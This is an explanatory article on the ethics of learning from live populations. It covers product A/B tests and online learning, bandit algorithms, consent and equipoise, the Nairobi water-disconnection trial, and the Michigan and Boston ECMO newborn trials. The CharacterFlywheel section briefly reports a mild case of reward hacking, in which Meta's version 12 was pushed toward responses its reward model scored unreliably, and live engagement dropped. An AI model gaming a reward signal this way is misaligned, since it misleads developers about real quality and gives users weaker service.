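# The ethics and risks of AI systems that learn by experimenting on live populations

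## How an AI system experiments on the people who use it

Many AI products improve through experiments on the people who use them. A company shows different users different answers, prices or rankings, records how they respond, and keeps the versions that score well. Governments do something similar when an algorithm helps decide whom to inspect and then learns from what the inspectors find. The method comes from randomized trials, which doctors ran on patients and economists later ran on villages. It raises the same moral questions as those trials: who has to agree, when it is fair to decide by chance who gets what, who else is affected, and whether a good result will hold when more people are included.

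Suppose a company runs two versions of a chat assistant, and version A has so far pleased slightly more people than version B. When a woman types a question, the software gives her version B anyway, because few people have tried it and her reaction will help show whether its weaker record is bad luck. She probably gets a decent answer, but nobody has told her that the company is learning from her reaction. Choosing an action partly to learn from it, rather than because it looks best now, is called exploration. The woman is part of a live population, meaning people going about their ordinary lives rather than volunteers in a laboratory.

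The standard way to learn from a live population is the randomized trial, a study that assigns people or places to different treatments, called arms, by chance and compares the outcomes. Chance makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. An A/B test is a randomized trial of two or more versions of a product, run on its users. Online platforms run such tests regularly, and Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) note in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* that critics object to the lack of meaningful oversight and user consent. They examined an alternative in which users choose a setting and researchers compare those who chose it with those who did not. This respects people's choices, but the two groups are no longer alike on average, so it is harder to tell whether the setting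 caused a difference between them.

### Three forms of learning from users

The simplest form is a fixed system under test, a product that does not change while people use it. Engineers build version B, compare it with version A and decide whether to launch it, so any learning is done by the staff rather than the product.

Batch retraining goes further. The company collects data on what users did, trains a new version on it, tests and releases that version, then starts again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. In each cycle, it filtered and sampled logged conversations, paid annotators to rank alternative replies, and trained "reward models" to predict which reply people would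 prefer. These models' predictions provided the reward signal, the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. Users' own behaviour had a smaller role. The team tried several behavioural signals and kept two for selecting training examples: whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up.

Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test on each candidate, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how many users engaged and how regularly) and 19.4% in depth (how much those users engaged). Meta set out to raise engagement, and these results don't show whether the extra chatting did users any good.

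In the live test of version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Based on the reward model's scores, the version's win rate against its predecessor had been 70.7% on conversations from users, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, because training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what its designers wanted. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. But it took a live test to show the damage, so some users were given the weaker version.

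One safeguard is a guardrail metric, a measure such as the rate of complaints that must not get worse for an experiment or launch to go ahead. Another is a fallback, a procedure set in advance that takes over when the learning system fails. A third is a rollback, which returns all users to an earlier version.

When a system retrains automatically, there is no pause between versions. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system of this kind built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When a user clicks on or likes an item, the software pairs that action with a record of what the system knew when it made the recommendation. A training machine uses the pair to adjust the model, and the changed parts go out every few minutes to the machines that serve users. Updates follow a schedule, so no engineer has to approve each new state of the model. Monolith also saves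 a full copy of the model's parameters once a day. The engineers meant these copies for recovery from hardware failures, but they would also need one to return the model to an earlier version.

Online learning means updating a system, while it stays in use, from the data its own deployment produces. Researchers differ on what counts as online. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the word for repeated rounds of deploying a model to users, retraining it on a server with the resulting data, and deploying it again, which is closer to batch retraining. Some systems combine the two forms. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, survey systems that adjust themselves during a deployment and that people then analyse and redesign before the next one. The time between versions can also be as short as hours, as with the coding agent made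 by the software company Cursor.

Language models can learn from what users write as well as from what they click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's original reply with what the same model would have written had it already seen the user's next message, and trains on the difference. The model can therefore learn from a reply such as "no, shorter" without anyone rating its answer. How broadly to apply such a correction is still a research question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may imply several changes that suit different circumstances, or give no reliable ground for a lasting change, as when a user wants a shorter answer because they are in a hurry.

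### How a bandit algorithm chooses

A system can learn from its users without exploring, by showing everyone the option that currently looks best and updating its estimates from the results. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, call this approach greedy and show how it can get stuck on an inferior option. Suppose three options succeed with 90%, 80% and 70% of users, and the system, knowing nothing about them, starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it happens to try the worst option first and that option succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above 50%, so it keeps choosing it. The estimate then settles near 70%, which is still higher than the estimates for the other two, so the system may never try them.

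A conventional randomized trial has the opposite fault of giving many participants a treatment that already looks worse, because it keeps the split between arms fixed regardless of interim results. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* treats such a trial as the extreme case in which every assignment is used for exploration.

A bandit algorithm shifts people toward the option, or "arm", that is doing best while still trying the others. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the original motive was to design "ethical" medical trials that would yield useful data while limiting harm to patients. Thompson sampling, one of the best-known bandit algorithms, dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials with two arms. Doctors later tried adaptive assignment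 on real patients, including newborns who needed life support. Internet companies adopted Thompson sampling decades after that.

In Thompson sampling the computer keeps, for each arm, a curve showing how plausible every possible success rate is, given the results so far. When each outcome is simply a success or a failure, a convenient curve is the beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Its average is α/(α + β), and it grows narrower as the two numbers grow. The procedure runs as follows:

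1. Give every arm the curve Beta(1, 1), a flat prior, which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.
2. When a user arrives, draw one success rate at random from each arm's curve.
3. Show the user the arm with the highest draw.
4. Record the outcome. For the arm shown, add 1 to α after a success or 1 to β after a failure. Leave the other arms' curves alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next user.

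Suppose version A has succeeded with 12 of 20 users and version B with 9 of 20. A's 12 successes and 8 failures give the curve Beta(13, 9), with an average of about 0.59. B's 9 successes and 11 failures give Beta(10, 12), with an average of about 0.45. The curves overlap a good deal. If the computer draws one value from each, A's is higher roughly 82% of the time. Given the flat priors and the data, this is both the probability that A is the better version and the chance that the next user gets A. If the computer updates only after a batch of users, about 82% of the batch will get A. If it updates after every user, the split changes with each result. The bandit algorithm immediately gives A to more users, even though a difference of three successes in twenty is weak evidence and would not lead a researcher to stop a conventional trial.

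Because the algorithm draws from the whole curve, it explores the arms it still has something to learn about. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. Two have each had a thousand trials, with success rates near 60% and 40%. The third has had only a handful, and its expected rate is about 40%. Thompson sampling almost never picks the second arm, but it sends about 18% of users to the third, which might still turn out best. A cruder method that explores by picking arms at random would send as many users to the second arm as to the third.

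Regret is the standard measure of the benefit users lose while the system learns. For a single user, it is the success rate of the best version minus that of the version the user got. Suppose the true rates in the example are 60% for A and 45% for B. Each user who gets B then loses 0.15 of a success on average, so the first 20 users of B lost 3 successes between them. Over the next 100 users, an even split would lose another 7.5 successes, while a split of 82 to 18 in favor of A would lose 2.7. If B were the better version by the same margin, the 82 to 18 split would lose 12.3 successes per 100 users until the algorithm corrected itself. Thompson sampling lowers regret on average, but it can raise it for people who arrive during a run of misleading results.

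Regret also reflects only what the reward signal measures. If the system is rewarded when a user keeps chatting, the sleep someone loses by chatting until three in the morning adds nothing to regret.

The basic method also assumes that success rates stay constant, which they seldom do among real users. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both succeed with 40% of users on weekdays and 60% at weekends. The algorithm splits 100 weekday users evenly, then gives A 90 of the 100 weekend users because A took an early lead by luck. At those success rates, A has 74 successes from 140 users, or 53%, and B has 26 from 60, or 43%. The two versions appear ten points apart only because A had a larger share of weekend users. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) describes this problem and adds that an algorithm that ignores it can earn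 less reward, which defeats its purpose. The remedy is to compare users only with others who arrived in the same period, which takes more care than comparing overall success rates.

### Consent, equipoise and effects on other people

Informed consent is agreement to take part, given freely by someone who knows what will be done and what the risks are. *The Belmont Report*, the 1979 document behind much of American research ethics, divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Clicking "accept" on terms of service that mention "improving our products" poorly satisfies at least the first two. In much medical and academic research, an ethics board (called an institutional review board in the United States) must approve research on people before it starts, and it checks how the researchers will obtain consent.

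Equipoise is real disagreement or uncertainty among experts about which arm is better for participants. It is a reply to the objection that a trial knowingly gives some people the worse treatment. According to *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*, a post published by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, equipoise holds when "reasonable and informed stakeholders disagree on the optimal policy". Random assignment then leaves nobody worse off in expectation. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, the philosopher Douglas MacKay, who developed the idea for government policy, asks whether one policy counts as superior if experts expect it to do better on one outcome but are unsure about the rest. This question comes up constantly in product tests, since a version can do better on engagement while nobody knows how it affects sleep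 or spending. A bandit algorithm adds another difficulty, because it keeps a running estimate of which arm is better while still sending some people to the other one.

MacKay (2020) argues in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* that random assignment also distributes benefits, because people in different arms of an experiment live under different policies. It therefore needs to be justified as a way of distributing benefits as well as a research method.

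Spillover, which statisticians also call interference, is an effect of one person's treatment on someone else. If version A of a shopping app helps its users find the last cheap tickets, users of version B find fewer left, and A looks better than it would if everybody had it. Spillover may also affect people who don't use the system, and nobody will have asked for their consent. Online learning can also cause spillover, because one user's feedback can change what the system does for the next user.

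Scaling failure is the loss of an effect when a programme that worked in a trial is expanded. It can happen even when the result was correct for the people tested, because they may have been unusual, or the staff who ran the trial may have taken more care than a large organisation can sustain.

### Where a learning system parts ways with a trial

An AI system that learns from its users can experiment on them without the protocol and ethics review that normally precede a trial. The protocol lists the trial's arms, the outcome researchers will measure, the number of participants and the stopping date, and the ethics board reads it before anyone enrols.

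An AI system's experiment on its users has no fixed end. Gazi and colleagues treat deployment and redeployment as a process that continues throughout a system's lifetime, because users and the technology around them change. Continual exploration is sensible engineering for this reason, but it means there is no date when someone must review the results and decide whether the experiment was worthwhile.

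These systems also lack a written protocol for each treatment, such as the description of the pill in a drug trial. A language model composes each reply afresh, and a system like Monolith changes slightly every few minutes, so a reviewer could at most approve the rules that produce the treatments.

Researchers may create new arms, the options being tested, after people have joined. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes a system for testing supportive text messages that let behavioural scientists add new messages while it ran, as users' ratings showed which ones were weaker. The aim was good, since users don't benefit from a fixed list of useless messages. But people who signed up early could agree only to a kind of message, and had to trust the team about any added later.

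Asking users for consent again at every change would be laborious and can bias the data. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which used a learning algorithm to choose how social networks respond to abusive accounts, explains why the researchers did not ask. They could not know in advance whom the system would flag, people who knew they were in a security study might behave differently, and volunteers might not resemble other users. The researchers relied instead on the networks' agreement, which they call proxy consent and compare to a university's permission for measurements on its campus network. The worry about bias is fair, but proxy consent is harder to accept because the company that agrees on its users' behalf also stands to gain from the result.

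In February 2016 Microsoft made an early attempt to treat all this as a single problem. It set up a research project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), because there had been very little public or scientific debate about how such experiments are designed and what they do to people over time. Later that year Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach published the main statement of the case, *Exploring or Exploiting* (2016). *Exploring or Exploiting* acknowledged that experimenting on users at scale was not new in computer science, and that tests on platforms such as Facebook had already caused controversy. But "autonomous experimentation", in which software takes over part of the running of the experiment, had escaped attention. The paper called the matter urgent because such techniques were already being tried on a massive scale, and because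 they bear on infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

Bird and colleagues raised questions about the design of these systems, their effects on users, and their resistance to some common mitigations. The last concern is still relevant because consent forms and ethics review work best when someone can describe the treatment beforehand, and an autonomous system may not have chosen it yet. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published later in Issues in Science and Technology, extends the concern to generative AI, which, like social media, constantly experiments on people without institutional checks.

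Bird and colleagues, who presented their work in November 2016, took their standards from the Belmont Report, which were to protect users' autonomy, minimize their risk, and distribute the risk fairly. Bandit algorithms come closest to meeting the second standard, since low regret means that fewer people get the worse arm, at least as measured by the reward signal. They do nothing specific to distribute risk fairly, because regret is a total that doesn't show who bears it. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), which cites Bird and colleagues, addressed this problem. According to the survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), it showed that the burden of exploration can fall unfairly on one subgroup, and that this burden can grow when the subgroup shares a system with the majority, even though the extra data speeds up learning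 overall. The survey also cites more hopeful results, in which certain simple algorithms can learn well enough without deliberate exploration, so that each person gets the system's best current guess. Those results hold only under particular mathematical conditions, and the survey calls for more research on learning in real settings.

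## Consent and the Nairobi water disconnections

In late 2018 Nairobi's public water company cut off the supply to nearly a hundred housing compounds, after a lottery decided which landlords in arrears would receive disconnection notices. The lottery was part of a randomized trial that the company ran with economists from the World Bank and two American universities. The trial involved no AI, and the policy it tested did not change as results came in. But people disagreed afterward about whose consent was needed and what people would have faced without the trial. Those questions are relevant to any experiment with a service that people depend on.

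### The lottery for notices

*Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a company in financial trouble. Between 2014 and 2018 it had connected about 137,000 people in informal settlements to piped water and sewers. Most lived in compounds, where several households share a tap and a toilet. A connection cost about $1,100. A World Bank grant covered 69%, and the landlord borrowed the rest from the company, repaying $6 a month on top of a water bill that averaged $4.20. By 2016, 40% of connected landlords had never paid anything. The service was also failing. In one settlement, the share of compounds that had received any water in the past week fell from 95% in 2014 to 40% in 2018.

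The gentler of the company's two remedies was a visit to the tenants, in which staff explained how much the landlord owed and how tenants could help get the bill paid. The economists chose 1,292 of 2,584 compounds at random for a visit, and staff completed 885 of the visits. The visits made no difference. A month later, about 30% of landlords had paid something, both in the compounds chosen for a visit and in the rest.

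The harsher remedy was disconnection. The landlords' contracts already allowed it after 30 days of arrears and a formal notice, but 82% of landlords were that far behind, too many for the company to cut off. For the trial, the company considered only landlords who owed more than $25 in service charges, roughly six months' worth, and had missed recent payments. The economists randomly chose 73 of 147 clusters of streets, then 327 of the 649 eligible compounds in those clusters to receive notices. The company agreed to leave the other eligible compounds alone during the study, both the 322 in the same clusters and 674 elsewhere. The economists compared these two groups to see whether landlords paid because a neighbour had received a notice, and found no such effect.

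Staff posted each notice on the compound's door and beside its tap. The notice gave 14 days to pay and a number to call to dispute the bill or ask for a payment plan. Landlords who were too poor to pay, or who agreed to a plan, kept their water, and tenants could pay the bill themselves. A text message, a phone call and a final visit followed before any water was cut off.

After a month, 41% of the landlords selected for a notice had paid something, compared with 11% of those on the control streets. After nine months, the figures were 53% and 33%. Landlords owed $76 on average, and the notices brought in about $9 more per compound, nearly all of it in the first month. The total across all 327 compounds was roughly $3,000. Green (2020), in *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics*, quotes Chris Prottas, the head of a water charity, who saw no evidence that such an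 increase would be enough to improve the service.

### What happened to the tenants

Tenants lost their water over debts their landlords owed. Rent included water in 93% of compounds, so most tenants had in effect already paid. Green reported that 97 of the 299 compounds that received notices lost water and sewage services, some for up to nine months. (The other 28 compounds in the draw had already lost their supply.) The 2021 revision of the economists' paper gives the number as 96, or 2.9% of the 3,253 compounds in the study. That percentage describes the effect on the settlements as a whole, but a tenant whose compound received a notice had about a one in three risk of losing service.

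Nine months after the cut-offs, the economists surveyed landlords and tenants. They found no clear difference between compounds with and without notices in water use, time spent fetching water, tenants' mental well-being or relations with landlords. They explain that the company reconnected most compounds once the landlord agreed to a payment plan, and that many residents bought water from kiosks anyway; only 31% of the comparison compounds relied mainly on piped water. This is decent evidence against large, lasting harm to the average tenant.

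The survey is weaker evidence about the tenants who were cut off. It compared compounds drawn to receive a notice with spared compounds in the same clusters of streets. About 70% of those drawn never lost their water in the trial, which dilutes any effect on the rest. Among the comparison compounds, 57% had a working connection. The estimate for the notice group was three percentage points lower, with a margin of error from 11 points lower to 5 points higher. The survey would have found an 11-point gap if more than a third of the disconnected compounds still had no working tap.

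A survey at nine months also could not show what people went through while the water was off. The economists had asked mothers about illness in young children but left the answers out of their analysis. They reasoned that few households had children under five, and that health was unlikely to differ because both groups had the same access to water. The second reason holds for the time of the survey, but not for the weeks or months without water.

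*When economists shut off your water*, a 2023 Africa Is a Country article by two academics and two community activists from Kayole, the area that includes one of the settlements, includes some accounts of that period. A landlord named Matthew told them that a disabled woman and his 95-year-old grandmother had to defecate in basins, which his wife emptied into a river. A survey average cannot rule out such experiences, though a few interviews don't establish how common they were. The article is less fair when it accuses the economists of ignoring the company's failings, because the 2021 paper reports both the collapse in supply and that about half of the landlords who had stopped paying gave lack of water as a reason.

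The economists also found that landlords in the notice group collected about $24 a month more in rent, mainly because more of them let out rooms, and suggested that this covered the higher bills. That is far more than the $9 they needed to cover over nine months. At the start, 71% of compounds in the notice group had paying tenants, compared with 64% in the other group, and the rent estimate shrank when the economists adjusted for this difference.

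### Whether the company would have done it anyway

When the first version of the paper appeared in July 2020, critics objected that nobody had asked the tenants for consent and that people have a right to water whether or not someone pays the bill. Kenya's constitution promises "clean and safe water in adequate quantities". Kawango Agot, who directs a Kenyan research organisation, told Green that it was unethical to run such a study on such a population. Kwame Owino, the head of a Kenyan think tank, replied that a Kenyan utility had chosen the methods and asked for the test, so he saw no reason to blame the researchers.

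The economists defended the study by saying that the company already disconnected people who did not pay and planned to do so more widely. They said the study affected only which households received notices, and argued that it reduced the danger because the company spared the comparison group. In October 2018, meter readers found that 8% of 1,384 compounds in two settlements outside the study were disconnected.

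The 8% figure suggests that the company was cutting people off without the economists' involvement, as do the 28 compounds that lost their supply before their notices arrived. But it isn't comparable with the study's 2.9%. The 8% includes every compound without service on the day of the visit, however long ago the company had cut it off, while the 2.9% covers only disconnections during the trial. According to Green, the economists also acknowledged in a footnote to the first version that the company had rarely enforced its policy in poor communities. Compared with that past practice, a notice raised a compound's risk. The trial lowered risk only compared with the wider enforcement that the company says it intended, and outsiders can't easily verify that intention.

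MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, asks whether the defence would be good enough even if it were true. He draws on a dispute over 15 mid-1990s trials of AZT, a drug that prevents pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Researchers in several poor countries gave some women a short, cheap course and others a placebo, although doctors in rich countries already had a longer course that worked. Most people in the dispute agreed that no participant should get a treatment expected to be worse than the "standard of care", but they disagreed about whether this meant the best treatment in the world or the best that the country's health system had a duty to provide.

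MacKay suggests that policy trials need a similar minimum, a "standard policy", which can be defined in two ways. The de facto standard is whatever policy people would have faced without the study. The de jure standard is the policy they are entitled to. The economists' reply relies on the de facto standard, which MacKay thinks permits too much, because if a government already treats people unjustly, researchers could assign them to any policy that is no worse.

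His own de jure standard is the best proven attainable policy, meaning the one with the best evidence of achieving something the government owes its residents, provided that it respects their rights and the government could sustain it if it raised and spent money justly. Because of that last condition, a government can't lower the standard by underfunding a service.

*The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), in which MacKay first set out the idea, applies it to a trial in New York. In 2010 the city randomly assigned 415 households at risk of homelessness to receive help from a prevention programme or go without. The programme was already turning away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money, so the trial left no more people without help than usual, which is enough to answer its critics under the de facto standard. MacKay argues that the city would still have acted wrongly if there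 was already good evidence that the programme worked and a just budget would have funded it in full.

MacKay does not reach a verdict on Nairobi. If the company could not afford to supply people who never paid, then residents had no claim to water without any threat of disconnection. But disconnection may still not have been the best attainable policy, and he says that judging this would require knowing more about the company's finances and its alternatives. According to the 2021 paper, the company had tried prepaid meters in middle-income neighbourhoods and abandoned them because of vandalism and cost. The economists also considered testing whether a more reliable supply would make people pay, but the layout of the pipes made this impossible. Residents interviewed for Africa Is a Country wanted a reliable supply and said they would pay for it. The trial compared notices with a temporary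 reprieve, so it does not show whether fixing the supply first would have worked better.

### Policy equipoise

MacKay's principle of policy equipoise applies the de jure standard to random assignment. In the 2018 version, a government may run or authorise a trial only if, for every arm, experts either are genuinely uncertain how it compares with the best proven attainable policy or know that it is better. Researchers whom the government authorises or funds have the same obligation.

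By 2020 MacKay had relaxed the rule. He now treats equipoise as sufficient, but not necessary, for random assignment to be fair. If a good programme can't reach everyone at once, for example, a lottery among people with equally strong claims may also be fair. An agency that can introduce the best attainable policy should do so, but one without that power may compare a new policy with an inferior existing one. MacKay imagines a US state that has refused to expand public health insurance and then runs a trial in which uninsured people get either minimal cover or none. The trial would leave nobody worse off, but it would still be wrong because the state could expand the insurance instead.

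Equipoise may not belong in development economics. Doctors need it because they owe each patient the best available treatment, a duty economists do not have to the people they study. A strict medical version of the rule would also forbid many trials of aid, because no one doubts that a free mosquito net, for example, is good for the person who gets it. The case for policy equipoise is that it avoids both problems, since the duty belongs to the government and the uncertainty is about which policy to adopt.

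In 2007 the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas arranged for public prenatal clinics in Kenya to offer mosquito nets at randomly chosen prices, from free to heavily subsidised. Experts disagreed about whether nets should be free. Jeffrey Sachs wanted to give them away so that more people would have them, while William Easterly thought people were more likely to use something they had paid for. A good trial could change minds on either side, and this one found that more women obtained and used nets when they were free. Because nobody could say beforehand which pricing policy Kenya owed these women, it was fair to assign prices at random. That does not settle whether the women should have been asked for their consent, or whether the risks were acceptable.

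Nairobi is a harder case. Coville and colleagues say that there was equipoise, because nobody knew whether the benefits would outweigh the costs for the company, its customers and other residents. The writers in Africa Is a Country say that there was obviously none for the research subjects. The two sides have different groups in mind. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether enforcement would benefit a settlement as a whole, since the money collected might improve everyone's supply. But the comparison compounds would share any improvement, while only compounds with notices could lose their water. During the trial, a tenant was therefore better off in the comparison group. MacKay and Chakrabarti, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, describe the principle as requiring disagreement about which policy is better for participants, and it is hard to see how the Nairobi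 trial could meet that requirement.

### When a government may experiment without asking

The economists obtained some consent. People agreed to be interviewed for the surveys, and tenants could refuse the gentler visits, as two out of 893 did. As consent for the disconnections, the economists point to the landlords' contracts. These contracts, which the tenants had never signed, covered disconnection for non-payment but not a lottery to decide who would be disconnected.

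MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that a government does not always need consent. They start with a puzzle about the Canadian province of Ontario, which asked people to agree before they joined a trial of a basic income. The province could have introduced the same income for everyone by law without asking any of them. The authors' answer is that consent protects people's control over their own lives, but nobody has a personal veto over matters that a legitimate government is entitled to decide, such as a sales tax. A government may therefore experiment without consent when:

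1. the institution that runs or authorises the trial has the right to make policy in that area; and
2. collecting the data does not violate participants' right to control their own lives.

In practice officials make mistakes and the public may lose trust, so for actual regulations the paper adds a third condition, that asking for consent would be impracticable. Asking might cost too much, or the people who agreed might differ too much from those who refused. The paper also allows a trial that infringes people's rights in a minor way, if consent is impracticable and the knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh the wrong.

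A 1980s trial of class sizes in Tennessee easily meets the conditions for proceeding without individual consent. The state legislature approved it, the schools collected much the same data as usual, and seeking every family's consent might have meant moving large numbers of pupils and teachers. The authors are more doubtful about a 1997 trial in Pakistan, in which researchers sprayed insecticide inside people's homes with the agreement of village elders but not of individual residents. It is unclear whether any government may spray a home without the householder's permission, and the authors doubt that doing so counts as a minor infringement.

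They do not discuss Nairobi, but the trial could meet all three of their conditions without the tenants' consent. The company set its own disconnection policy, used its own billing records and asked people before interviewing them. Landlords in arrears would have been unlikely to volunteer to be cut off. This argument holds only if the company had the right to cut off tenants for a landlord's debt. If residents have a right to water that doesn't depend on payment, the company had no such right, and the objection about consent depends on the objection about water.

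People can be told about an experiment even when their consent is unnecessary. MacKay and Chakrabarti suggest publishing an experiment's important features as one way to be open about it. The Nairobi notices explained the debt, the deadline and how to appeal. The economists do not mention the lottery when describing the notices, and Green listed whether participants knew they were in a trial among the questions still unanswered.

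### Explaining the ethics in print

Ethics boards at Maseno University in Kenya and at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, approved the trial before it began. Prottas wanted such boards to be more open, so that outsiders could find out what they had discussed and what protections were in place. The economists' 2021 revision provided some of this information, with a seven-page appendix on ethics and links to the approval letters.

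They drew partly on a proposal made that year by Edward Asiedu, Dean Karlan, Monica Lambon-Quayefio and Christopher Udry, who wanted social scientists to attach a structured ethics appendix to their papers. In it, researchers would state whether there was policy equipoise and, if not, whether scarcity justified a lottery. They would also disclose how much control they had over the programme, what harm it or the data collection might do to participants and others, any conflicts of interest, and any limits on their freedom to publish. Finally, they would explain how they planned to report back to the people they studied and how others might misuse the findings. The risk of misuse matters for Nairobi because the political scientist Raul Pacheco-Vega worried that the paper would encourage other utilities to cut people off.

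An appendix can only protect participants if researchers work through its questions before the trial starts. The economists published theirs more than two years after the disconnections, and public criticism also came too late to help anyone in the trial. The higher threshold for arrears, the repeated warnings, the hardship appeal and the option of quick reconnection limited the harm at the time. The appendix mentions no rule for halting the disconnections if tenants were suffering, and the economists did not survey tenants until months later.

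### What changes when the system learns

A company that compares two existing versions of a product can make the Nairobi economists' argument with some force, because each user would have had one version or the other anyway. The argument fails when a system creates new treatments, such as a style of reply that no earlier version of an assistant used, because nobody would have encountered them without the experiment. The fair comparison is then with the version people were using before, and the company needs some reason to expect that the new one won't be worse for them. Having such a reason meets only the de facto standard. A city that lets a learning system decide whose water to cut off would also have to meet MacKay's de jure standard. His principle covers only trials that a government runs, authorises or funds, so it leaves open what a private company owes its users.

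Consent is also difficult because a learning system may not have chosen its treatments when people sign up. The Nairobi contract at least named the penalty, and the notice gave people two weeks to contest it. People can still agree to limits on what a learning system may vary, and the company can ask again before going beyond them. Government authority is no substitute for their consent. Tennessee's legislature could approve a trial of small classes because it knew what a small class was, but it could not have judged a teaching method that a computer had not yet devised.

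## Shifting odds in the newborn life-support trials

The economists in Nairobi fixed each compound's chance of receiving a disconnection notice before their trial began. From 1982 to 1984, doctors at the University of Michigan ran a trial on newborns with failing lungs in which the chance of getting each treatment changed after every patient. The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, in which a machine drains blood from the baby, adds oxygen, warms it and pumps it back so that the lungs can rest. The trial used no AI, and the two treatments stayed the same throughout, but the rule for assigning them used the results to change the odds, much as a bandit algorithm does.

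### An urn that changed with each result

In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues report that before their trial they had tried ECMO on 40 dying babies who weighed more than two kilograms at birth, and 28 had survived. They felt they had to run a randomized trial, but they did not want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the babies. For the trial they chose babies whom they gave at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional care, which meant a ventilator and drugs.

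They used a method called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, a statistician draws a ball to choose the treatment, then puts it back. If the baby recovers, the statistician adds a ball for the treatment the baby received, and if the baby dies, a ball for the other treatment. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind, the draws stop and all later babies get that treatment.

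| Baby | ECMO balls to conventional balls | Chance of conventional care | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | ECMO, lived |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 33% | Conventional care, died |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 25% | ECMO, lived |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 20% | ECMO, lived |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 9% | ECMO, lived |

Babies 5 to 9 also drew ECMO and lived. Two more babies then received ECMO without a draw, and both lived. The usual summary of the trial is eleven survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional care, although only nine of the eleven drew ECMO.

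Such a lopsided trial was fairly likely. If every baby on ECMO lives and every baby on conventional care dies, ten draws have a 36% chance of putting no more than one baby on conventional care. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three of each would have been better.

### Why many doctors were not convinced

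The comparison group was only one baby, who was also the sickest in the study, according to commentators cited in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989). Teaching slides from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, include the objection that the trial might have gone differently if that baby had survived. The baby was the second in the trial, and if it had lived, the urn would have given the third baby even odds instead of three to one.

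The small group also weakened the statistical evidence. Ware cites a calculation that, if the treatments were equally good, a result this favourable to ECMO would have had about a 5% chance. If five babies had received each treatment, and all five on ECMO had lived while all five on conventional care had died, the chance would have been 0.4%.

The case for ECMO therefore depended heavily on the high death rate among earlier babies, and the Michigan doctors had not published the data behind that rate. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs, survived on a modified form of conventional care. Ware and a medical colleague, Michael Epstein, also objected that the trial's rule always selected one treatment as better, so if the two were equally good, it would select the new one half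 the time.

In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry replied that this error rate averages over results that might have happened but did not. He thought the actual results, together with the history of earlier patients, were ample evidence for ECMO. That is reasonable if the earlier patients are a fair comparison, which the sceptics doubted.

### Two more trials

Ware and his colleagues in Boston thought the evidence was too weak to justify routine use of ECMO, but they worried about giving babies an inferior treatment. At their two hospitals, 11 of 13 babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension had died in 1982 and 1983. In their trial, which began in 1986, they assigned babies to the two treatments with even odds until four had died on one, then gave every later baby the other.

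Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, while all nine on ECMO lived. The next 20 babies received ECMO, and 19 lived. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989), the trial's medical report, gives the overall survival rates as 97% with ECMO and 60% with conventional care. The doctors had expected about 20% to survive on conventional care. Ten babies are too few to establish the true rate, but the result supported the sceptics' suspicion that past deaths were a poor guide to survival on conventional care.

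The trial still did not end the dispute. If the treatments were equally good, a difference this favourable to ECMO among the 19 babies assigned by chance had a 5.4% probability, just above the customary limit of 5%. Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, quotes the statistician Stuart Pocock, who considered 19 patients too few for strong evidence. Worrall objects that this gives no weight to the 20 babies who followed. But more of those babies had been born at other hospitals, 15 of the 20 compared with nine of the first 19. All four deaths on conventional care were among babies born elsewhere, so the later group was probably at higher risk, which makes ECMO's record with them more impressive. In another trial, a change in the patients could just as easily make the new treatment look better than it is.

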